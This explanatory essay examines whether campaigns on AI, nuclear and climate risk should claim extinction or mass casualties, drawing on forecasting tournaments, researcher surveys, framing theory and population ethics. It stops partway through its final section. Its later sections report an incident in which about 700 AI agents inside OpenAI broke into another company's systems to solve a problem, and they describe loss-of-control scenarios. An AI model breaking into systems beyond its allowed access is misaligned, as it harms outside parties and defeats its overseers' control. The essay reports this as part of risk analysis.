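# Extinction or mass casualties: how campaigns against catastrophic risks choose their core claims

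## What does a campaign choose when it chooses its core claim?

A campaign against a catastrophic risk bases its demand for action on a core claim about what could happen. Campaigners against nuclear war, climate change and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) have all had to decide how large a disaster that claim should describe. An extinction claim is that the hazard could kill every human being. A mass-casualty claim is that it could kill many people, anywhere from dozens to billions, without ending the species. The extinction claim describes a greater loss, but people dispute it more and it is usually harder to support.

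The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a well-known extinction claim, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several people from older movements also signed, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock, and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. No leader of Meta had signed at its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. In their announcement,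 *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in mainstream politics without seeming extreme.

A hypothetical mass-casualty version might read, "Reducing the risk that AI kills millions of people should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war." The wording changes little and the demand is the same, but the comparison with other hazards becomes more even. In the review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be its primary cause. The actual statement therefore compares a risk of extinction with two hazards that people fear mainly because they could cause mass death.

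### Thresholds on a scale of deaths

Most terms for very large disasters mark points on one scale, the number of people who die. Extinction is at the top. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments humans inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Forecasters need a threshold they can measure, so a 2022 tournament on global risks counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

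A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, but researchers disagree about how large. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918 killed somewhere between 17.4 million and 100 million people, 1 to 5 percent of those then alive, so it was a global catastrophe only by the lower standard. The tournament also used 10 percent but required the deaths to occur within five years. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests took decades.

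"Mass casualties" has no agreed minimum, and some AI laws set the threshold in the dozens. A campaigner who uses the phrase without a number leaves the audience to assume one.

Existential catastrophe does not fit on a scale of deaths, because people can survive it. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for desirable development. In three of his four classes, people survive, but humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives more concrete cases. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population permanently at subsistence level. Extreme climate change could permanently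 reduce the number of people the Earth can support. A totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world, and this need not begin with mass death.

This matters for campaigners because many of them use "existential" and "extinction" as synonyms. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises speakers to say "human extinction" rather than "existential risk", on the ground that jargon alienates newcomers. The plainer phrase is easier to grasp, but it is a different claim and leaves out anyone whose main fear is a permanent dictatorship equipped with AI.

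The choice of threshold can also cause offence. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide from existential risks by definition and puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection in his original paper, *Existential Risks* (2002). He classed a conventional world war as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover, and added that endurable did not mean acceptable. This answers the objection logically, but a campaign also has to speak to people whose own group has faced annihilation, and the answer may not satisfy them.

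### How bad, how likely, by what route, how soon

A full core claim states how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, how it would come about and how soon. Bostrom rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its severity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. A campaign also needs to explain how the hazard would lead to deaths and when this would happen, because it is asking somebody to act by some date.

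The 2023 statement specifies only how bad the outcome could be. A signatory could put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or one in two, expect it in five years or eighty, and have any mechanism in mind. This openness presumably helped persuade so many people to sign, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence that the signatories agree on anything except that the risk deserves attention.

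Disagreement about the route to catastrophe does the most damage to a common programme, because the remedy depends on the route. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe. People could use AI to wage more destructive wars, or it could contribute to military escalation. AI could advance other dangerous fields, such as pathogen engineering, faster than governments can respond. Or people could lose control of a system that plans better than they do and is indifferent to their survival. Researchers tie loss of control most directly to extinction. A campaigner worried about pathogens and one worried about loss of control can both sincerely say that AI could kill millions, but the first may be content with strict rules for laboratories, while the second may want nobody to build the system at all.

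People are also not always most concerned about the worst outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of AI risks in the areas they knew, then each picked the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from all 24 risks. The picks were widely spread, and weapons and cyberattacks came top with only 26.8 percent, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked twentieth by severity but eighth among the concerns. The study suggests that its severity scale may have missed considerations that mattered to experts, or that risks outside their own fields were more salient to them.

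### What extinction entails

If a hazard kills everyone, it also kills ten million people. An extinction claim therefore entails the corresponding mass-casualty claim, and the probability of mass casualties can never be lower than the probability of extinction. Written out for a single hazard and a single period:

P(mass casualties) = P(extinction) + P(mass casualties with survivors)

A catastrophe is at least as likely as extinction, because extinction counts as a catastrophe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-range prediction, gave 9 percent and 1 percent. So both groups expected most catastrophes to leave survivors.

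People do not always respect the rule when the wording hides it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and worded one question in three ways. The broadest version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another version counted only cases that came about because humans could not control advanced AI, and another only cases within the next 100 years. Each of these describes a part of what the broadest version covers, so neither deserves a higher number. The medians were 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording, and the broadest version drew 5, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which uses the survey as a benchmark. At least one narrower version must have drawn 10. Medians cannot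 convict any single researcher of inconsistency, but they do suggest that naming a route can make an outcome seem likelier. (All three versions also put extinction and disempowerment into one question, so none of them yields a probability of extinction alone.)

The rule holds only when both claims concern the same hazard, the same routes to harm and the same period. Someone can consistently think that humanity is more likely to lose control of AI and die out this century than a terrorist is to use AI to kill a million people before 2030. For that person, the mass-casualty claim is more likely to be wrong. The rule also fails for existential catastrophe in the wide sense, which includes permanent tyranny, because such a tyranny need not involve any particular number of deaths.

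New evidence can change the probability of extinction while barely changing the probability of mass death. Suppose a hypothetical hazard has a 10 percent chance of killing many millions, including a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If research shows that survivors could feed themselves after all, the chance of extinction drops to 0.1 percent, while the chance of mass death hardly changes. If research instead shows that the hazard would be deadlier than previously thought, extinction becomes more likely, but the chance of mass death may stay at 10 percent because the same disasters would kill more people.

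Nuclear war is the standard real case. One modelling team, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. Even the higher estimate leaves billions alive, and we can't tell from a death toll what would happen to them. The case for extinction through loss of control of AI rests instead on an argument about what a highly capable and indifferent system would do, and it doesn't depend on a record of smaller AI disasters. A critic can fully accept the evidence on AI-assisted pathogens and reject that argument, or vice versa.

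### How sociologists describe the choice

Sociologists who study social movements use the term "frame" for the way a message selects and presents a problem, its cause, its remedy and the reason to act. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews some fifteen years of research on how activists construct frames, and divides framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a solution and a plan for reaching it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. A core claim belongs mostly to the diagnosis, which in turn tends to limit which remedies look reasonable.

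By this standard the 2023 statement is nearly all diagnosis, and even that is thin. It names AI but blames nobody and proposes no policy. There is some evidence that such gaps hurt campaigns. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes a study of fifteen organisations that worked on behalf of homeless people. The most important factor in whether they reached their goals was an articulate diagnosis and prognosis. An articulate group would, for instance, complain about conditions in shelters to the people who ran them, while a vaguer group would blame "the government" for "homelessness". Fifteen local groups are limited evidence about world politics, but the finding raises the possibility that the size of the disaster matters less than whether the campaign can say who should do what.

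To be believed, a frame also needs what Benford and Snow call empirical credibility, an apparent fit with events in the world. Campaigners must be able to point to something that their audience will accept as a sign that the claim is true, whether or not it is. The audience may be small, as with the Heaven's Gate group, which found its belief in a spacecraft behind a comet credible enough to die for. Extinction claims are at a disadvantage because nobody can point to an earlier human extinction, whereas campaigners who warn of mass casualties can cite Hiroshima or the influenza of 1918. These precedents help less with AI because they show what bombs and viruses do, and campaigners must still argue that AI would contribute to such a disaster.

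Campaigners can make up for some of a claim's lack of credibility through the speaker's standing, which Benford and Snow list as a separate source of credibility. The 2023 statement relies almost entirely on the standing of its signatories. Its single sentence gives no evidence, and it is followed by hundreds of names and job titles that give readers reason to defer to the people who signed.

Motivational framing draws on four kinds of appeal, which Benford identified among American activists against nuclear weapons:

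- severity: the problem is grave
- urgency: it needs attention now
- efficacy: acting together can change the outcome
- propriety: people have a duty to act

An extinction claim makes the strongest possible appeal to severity, but this can undermine the appeal to efficacy, the belief that action can help. Benford found that talk of how grave and urgent the nuclear threat was weakened activists' own sense that they could do anything about it. The Center for AI Safety similarly warns its speakers that a message without hope leaves people feeling hopeless. In the 2023 press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added an appeal to efficacy by recalling that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

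These categories are more useful as a checklist than as a basis for prediction. Benford and Snow introduce many of their propositions about which frames succeed with the word "hypothetically", and they note that few studies examine frames that failed. The theory can explain equally well why an extinction claim's severity might move people and why the claim might fail to.

### The third option

Campaigners can also lead with proximate harms, which are happening now or are easy for people to imagine in their own lives, such as losing a job or falling for a faked voice on the phone. These harms are attractive because a frame built on them fits the audience's everyday experience, a quality Benford and Snow call experiential commensurability. Campaigns rarely choose only one kind of claim. The Center for AI Safety issued a statement on extinction, but it also tells speakers to point to real incidents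 such as deepfake fraud and build from there towards the larger danger.

Critics of extinction claims often have this option in mind when they say that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that charge largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Similarly, in an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result but cautions that it concerns individuals and does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

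Like Hoes and Gilardi's study, most experiments on messages about AI compare extinction with immediate harms, and few compare it with mass casualties. If a message about jobs outperforms one about extinction, the likely reasons include that the threat to jobs is familiar and near in time. A warning that AI could help kill ten million people has neither advantage.

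## How well supported are extinction estimates and mass-casualty estimates?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of mass death partly by counting past events. Wars, pandemics and famines have killed millions of people many times, and dividing the number of such events by the years on record gives a rough annual frequency. Human extinction has never happened, so any estimate of it must come from a model of the hazard, an argument about unprecedented circumstances, or judgement.

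Counting past events also takes judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) about nuclear weapons and other global risks. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes how forecasters looked for a base rate, the frequency of an event so far. A nuclear disaster that killed a tenth of humanity had never happened. Hostile use of a nuclear weapon had happened once or twice in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately. Some forecasters excluded the Second World War as an outlier, which reduced the count of hostile uses to zero.

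The absence of cases so far does not show that the risk is zero. Some participants used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not occurred in n years probably has an annual chance below 3/n. Here the rule gives an upper limit of about 4 percent a year. At that limit, a catastrophe by 2100 would be almost certain, so the rule barely narrows the estimate. One team reported that the choice of base rate alone could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

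For some hazards, researchers can use data on small events to estimate the risk of large ones. Asteroids are the best case, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The same physics governs small and large impacts. Researchers have no comparable basis for estimating the risk from AI. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, whereas the worry is about future ones.

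### What the tournament found

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments. Because the answers couldn't be scored until 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000.

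The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear figures come from the institute itself. The last column is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

| Hazard | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
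| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The last column is a rough guide to how much the extinction claim adds to the mass-casualty claim. By the superforecasters' figures, about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with between one in six and one in four AI catastrophes. The ratio looks much lower over short periods. The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02 percent and the chance of catastrophe at 0.35 percent, a ratio of about 6 percent. A campaigner who says that AI could kill everyone within a few years therefore goes further beyond the mass-casualty claim than one who says it could happen this century.

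However, finding the typical forecaster's view of how often catastrophe ends in extinction requires dividing each person's two answers before taking the median. Dividing the group's medians can give a different result. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe 2, 10 and 20 percent, and extinction 1, 0.1 and 10 percent, respectively. The medians are 10 and 1 percent, which suggests that a tenth of catastrophes end in extinction. But the forecasters' own ratios are 50, 1 and 50 percent, with a median of 50 percent. The samples are also small, with about 30 AI experts and only 13 nuclear experts behind these medians.

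The table also shows that the nuclear experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The forecasts for 2030 include a third, much lower threshold, a single nuclear event that kills more than 1,000 people. The experts put the probability of such an event at 4.5 percent and the superforecasters put it at 4 percent, though only four nuclear experts answered. The experts' estimates for the same date were again twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but twenty times theirs for extinction. The institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

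On AI, experts and superforecasters disagree widely about catastrophe as well as extinction. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is eight times as high. A nuclear campaigner can therefore avoid most of this dispute by talking about mass death instead of extinction, but most of it remains for an AI campaigner who does the same and still means the death of a tenth of humanity.

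The written reasons help explain the difference. Some of the sceptics' arguments that Hadshar collects apply only to extinction. Killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, and millions of people live in remote places where an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Other arguments apply equally to mass death: advanced AI may not arrive in time, it may improve security as well as threaten it, and people may refuse to let it run critical systems. But several of the routes that worried participants would be unlikely to stop at killing a tenth of humanity. A system that used up the resources people need to live, or cooled the planet for its own purposes, would affect people in remote places too. Somebody who finds those routes plausible has reason to think extinction is not much less likely than catastrophe.

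### Who answered, and how well they predict

Neither group is a neutral panel. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members prioritize preventing extinction. Another commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange conclusions.

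One result suggests that the catastrophe estimates are more stable than the extinction estimates. The 20 percent of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of 1.82 percent for AI catastrophe by 2100, close to the 2.13 percent for all superforecasters. Their median for extinction was 0.088 percent, less than a quarter of the whole group's. The best-scoring experts were lower than experts as a whole on both questions, at 3 percent for catastrophe and 0.24 percent for extinction, but there were only five of them. I would not rely on this result too heavily if I were a sceptic, because Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting each other, and they are a fairly small social circle.

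*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two sides. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent.

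Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers these 38 of 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

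Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the check gives no reason to trust worried forecasters over unworried ones, or the reverse. The superforecasters' errors therefore don't show that their low figures for extinction are wrong. The experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters across all the questions, and both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Individual forecasters, on average, did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change.

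Expecting slow AI progress explains only part of the superforecasters' optimism. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times as high under the same assumption.

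### What AI researchers say

Surveys reach many more people than a tournament and take much less of each person's time. The best known are the AI Impacts surveys, which Katja Grace has led since 2016. In the 2023 round, the median answer to the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

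The next survey collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median on the same question had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings combined, 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The lowest quarter gave 1 percent or less. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread to mean that the field has no consensus for an outsider to defer to.

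The question still combines extinction with disempowerment, so these figures do not support the common claim that researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The question also left out mass casualties, so the surveys cannot show how much more likely researchers think mass casualties are than extinction.

The estimates also depend on who replies. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent produced a reply, which left 1,580 people in the analysis. Portfolio reports the survey team's warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the team drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about how far the field can go. That could raise the estimates, because people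 who doubt that AI will become powerful have less reason to fear it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Self-selection was extreme at a public Harvard event on AI risk, where the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent before the discussion began.

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. The researchers gave a median date of 2042 for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when it will be possible to automate every occupation. The two dates are hard to reconcile, and the survey team says it does not know why the 56-year gap is so large. In the 2023 round, the gap was 69 years.

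The answer format can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still reduce an estimate of 3 percent to a fraction of 1 percent.

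Campaigners also quote individuals, who can be bolder than any median. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is a claim about extinction alone and about a short period. The tournament's AI experts had given 1.1 percent for the whole period to 2050. Hubinger works with newer systems than they had seen, so the comparison does not refute him, but it does show that his figure was far above the usual specialist forecast. (The article's own summary says "this decade" instead of "the next decade", which cuts the period by more than half.)

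### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by reasoning from similar past events, by deducing the risk from a reliable theory, or by using judgement. In their view, the past events proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are not evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and AI has no reliable theory of the kind that exists for asteroids. Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, reports that even with forecasts of exactly zero excluded, one participant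 in twenty gave AI an annual risk equivalent to about one in a million or less over the whole period.

People usually decide which judgements to trust by looking at a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below a floor ε, here 1 percent. If true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor matters for only a share ε of events. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the better forecaster gains about ε on each of those, which comes to

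ε × ε = ε² per forecast on average.

Individual scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, and the noise in their average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N. The difference becomes detectable when √(0.1/N) is well below ε², so N must be around 1/ε⁴. For a floor of 1 percent, that is about a hundred million forecasts. The Brier score, which measures squared error, requires about a trillion.

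This argument weakens extinction estimates the most. Three of the four extinction medians in the table are below 1 percent, where no forecasting record could reveal an exaggeration, while all four catastrophe medians are above 1 percent. But the rest of the critique applies to both claims. There is no reference class or theory for AI killing a tenth of humanity either, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody should take the tournament's figures for AI catastrophe too seriously.

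They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons for bias in the other direction but do not examine them. They think that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, so a reader can reject it without disputing anything they say about forecasting.

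Molly Hickman, who had moved from the Forecasting Research Institute to the prediction platform Metaculus, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that numbers make disagreements clearer. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "very unlikely" meant, their answers differed widely. But an example from Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that people can also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

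Hickman's main example is the war in Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while published commentators disagreed widely. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports the use of forecasting, but the question resolved within three months and concerned a familiar kind of event, so it does not show that anybody can tell a 1 percent chance of extinction from a 0.01 percent chance. Hickman hardly claims that it does, since she says that the exact distribution of doom estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a disaster.

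Her better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which requires some view of how large the risk is with and without restrictions. A reader commenting on their essay similarly objects that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they shouldn't be confident that restrictions would backfire either. I think this objection succeeds. Their critique gives a campaigner good reason not to build a core claim around a precise percentage, but it cannot show that the danger is small. They call the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* "admirably blunt" for not giving a number, although they strongly disagree with it.

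Another difficulty is that most forecasts already allow for some human response. In a 2026 survey, some forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A low estimate that assumes governments will act is a poor argument against government action. Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody would try to deflect one. Another commenter on the essay doubts that AI risk has a similar baseline, since companies also make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

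### Is the smaller claim better supported for AI?

That depends mostly on how many deaths the campaigner has in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June results of the 2026 survey just mentioned, which is part of a standing panel. The panel considered whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while the public's figure was 35 percent. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts here, although they had been less worried about every catastrophe in the tournament.

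A campaigner can therefore say that both groups think a serious AI disaster is more likely than not, but not that they expect mass deaths, because financial damage alone would count as a disaster. The forecasters most often had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, which can cause huge financial losses without killing many people. They less often had in mind the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

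The estimates drop sharply at the 10 percent threshold and depend on how fast AI improves. If AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives it a 2 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 percent. That is a little below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular rate of progress, though the two panels consist of different people. For the fast scenario, the institute also divided each expert's estimate for an AI catastrophe by the same expert's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median result was 67 percent, which is also the ratio of the two median estimates, 10 and 15 percent.

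Many mass-casualty claims fall between 50 deaths and 800 million deaths, and there is little evidence for claims in this range. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports on a group of more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The group estimated a 10 percent chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. Financial losses alone would meet that condition, so the estimate cannot support the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing over a million people.

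To do better, a campaigner has to defend a particular route. Pathogens have the clearest precedents, since pandemics have killed millions, but that does not show that AI would help anyone make one. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in a randomised trial, published in 2026, with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. They found no significant difference on their main measure between people with and without help from AI models. This counts against the claim that chatbots already let amateurs make weapons. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that AI could help people make them, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, the models dated from mid-2025, and novices are not the only people who might try. NDTV notes that Anthropic and Google have both disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. That is evidence that some people want to do this,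 but it does not show that the models would enable them to succeed.

The most relevant recent evidence on loss of control is an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems to solve a problem, the L.A. Times reports. Before then, campaigners had only thought experiments to show that a system might break the law in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to be harmful. The incident supports the extinction and mass-casualty claims about equally. A system that nobody can stop might kill thousands of people or everyone, and judging which is more likely still requires an argument about what goals such a system would have and what it could do.

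## How much does the case for action depend on extinction?

If extinction is only a little worse than a disaster that kills most people, campaigners lose little by leading with the claim of mass death, which is easier to support. If it is a million times worse, even a small and poorly supported chance of extinction could outweigh everything else. Three writers argued for the second view in the early 1980s, when many people feared a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

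In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a large nuclear war could conceivably kill everyone. In a review for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains that Schell saw two losses in extinction: living people would die early, and future generations would never exist. Schell thought both incalculable but called the second "supreme".

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As Schubert, Caviola and Faber recount in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the opposite. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more.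 Parfit can be right only if extinction destroys something more than those last 80 million people, such as the future their descendants would have had.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, put a number on that future. Some people had argued that the gap between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone was only a factor of ten. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, replied that they had left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. His total implies a population of about 5 billion:

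10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years = 100,000 lifetimes

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

Sagan said the stakes were a million times greater in extinction than in a smaller nuclear war, which is the ratio of the 500 trillion future people who would never be born to the 500 million people the smaller war would kill.

### Do people who never exist count?

Many people think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On its strictest version, nobody is harmed by never being born, so Sagan's 500 trillion future people do not count. The deaths of people now alive still count, and so does whatever the living would lose by knowing that nobody will follow them. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mostly criticises other parts of the argument, but he grants that a view of this kind might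 defeat it even if the number of future people is astronomical.

Parfit had a well-known reply to the strict version. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a government ruins the climate of the 23rd century, the people living then would not have existed under a better policy, so the strict view implies that the government has harmed none of them as long as their lives are worth living. Few people accept that. But someone can add a duty not to make future lives worse than they need be, without adding a duty to create any, and the amended view still gives no weight to Sagan's 500 trillion potential people.

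Schell tried to justify his concern about extinction in two ways. He first argued that living people need successors, since art, marriage and politics would wither if we expected to be the last generation. McMahan objects that other things could damage our lives as much without being as bad as extinction. Schell also wrote that people should be born "for their own sakes". McMahan responds by imagining a choice between settling one planet and settling two. Leaving the second planet empty would deny life to roughly as many people as extinction on Earth would. If the number of lives is what matters, leaving it empty is as bad as extinction, and McMahan doubts that Schell would accept this.

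The objection applies equally to Sagan's 500 trillion. A defender has to say that humanity's continuation matters in itself, apart from how many people get to live. Many people seem to agree. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that participants preferred a long future with few people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. Sagan also listed culture, science, the planet's evolutionary history and the efforts of our ancestors among the things that extinction would undo. These losses don't depend on counting unborn people, but they don't produce a figure like one million either.

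### Would the future be long and good?

Sagan's calculation assumes that the future will be good as well as long. If most future lives were miserable, the same arithmetic would count in favour of extinction. The calculation also assumes that humanity either dies in this war or lasts ten million years.

Thorstad grants that it is good to create happy people and attacks this second assumption. Humanity has to survive every century in turn, and a campaign that prevents extinction in this century does not prevent it in the next. If each century carries the same risk r, the chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², of three (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding these up for Sagan's population gives

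expected future people ≈ 5 billion × (1 − r) ÷ r

The table applies this formula to Sagan's figures.

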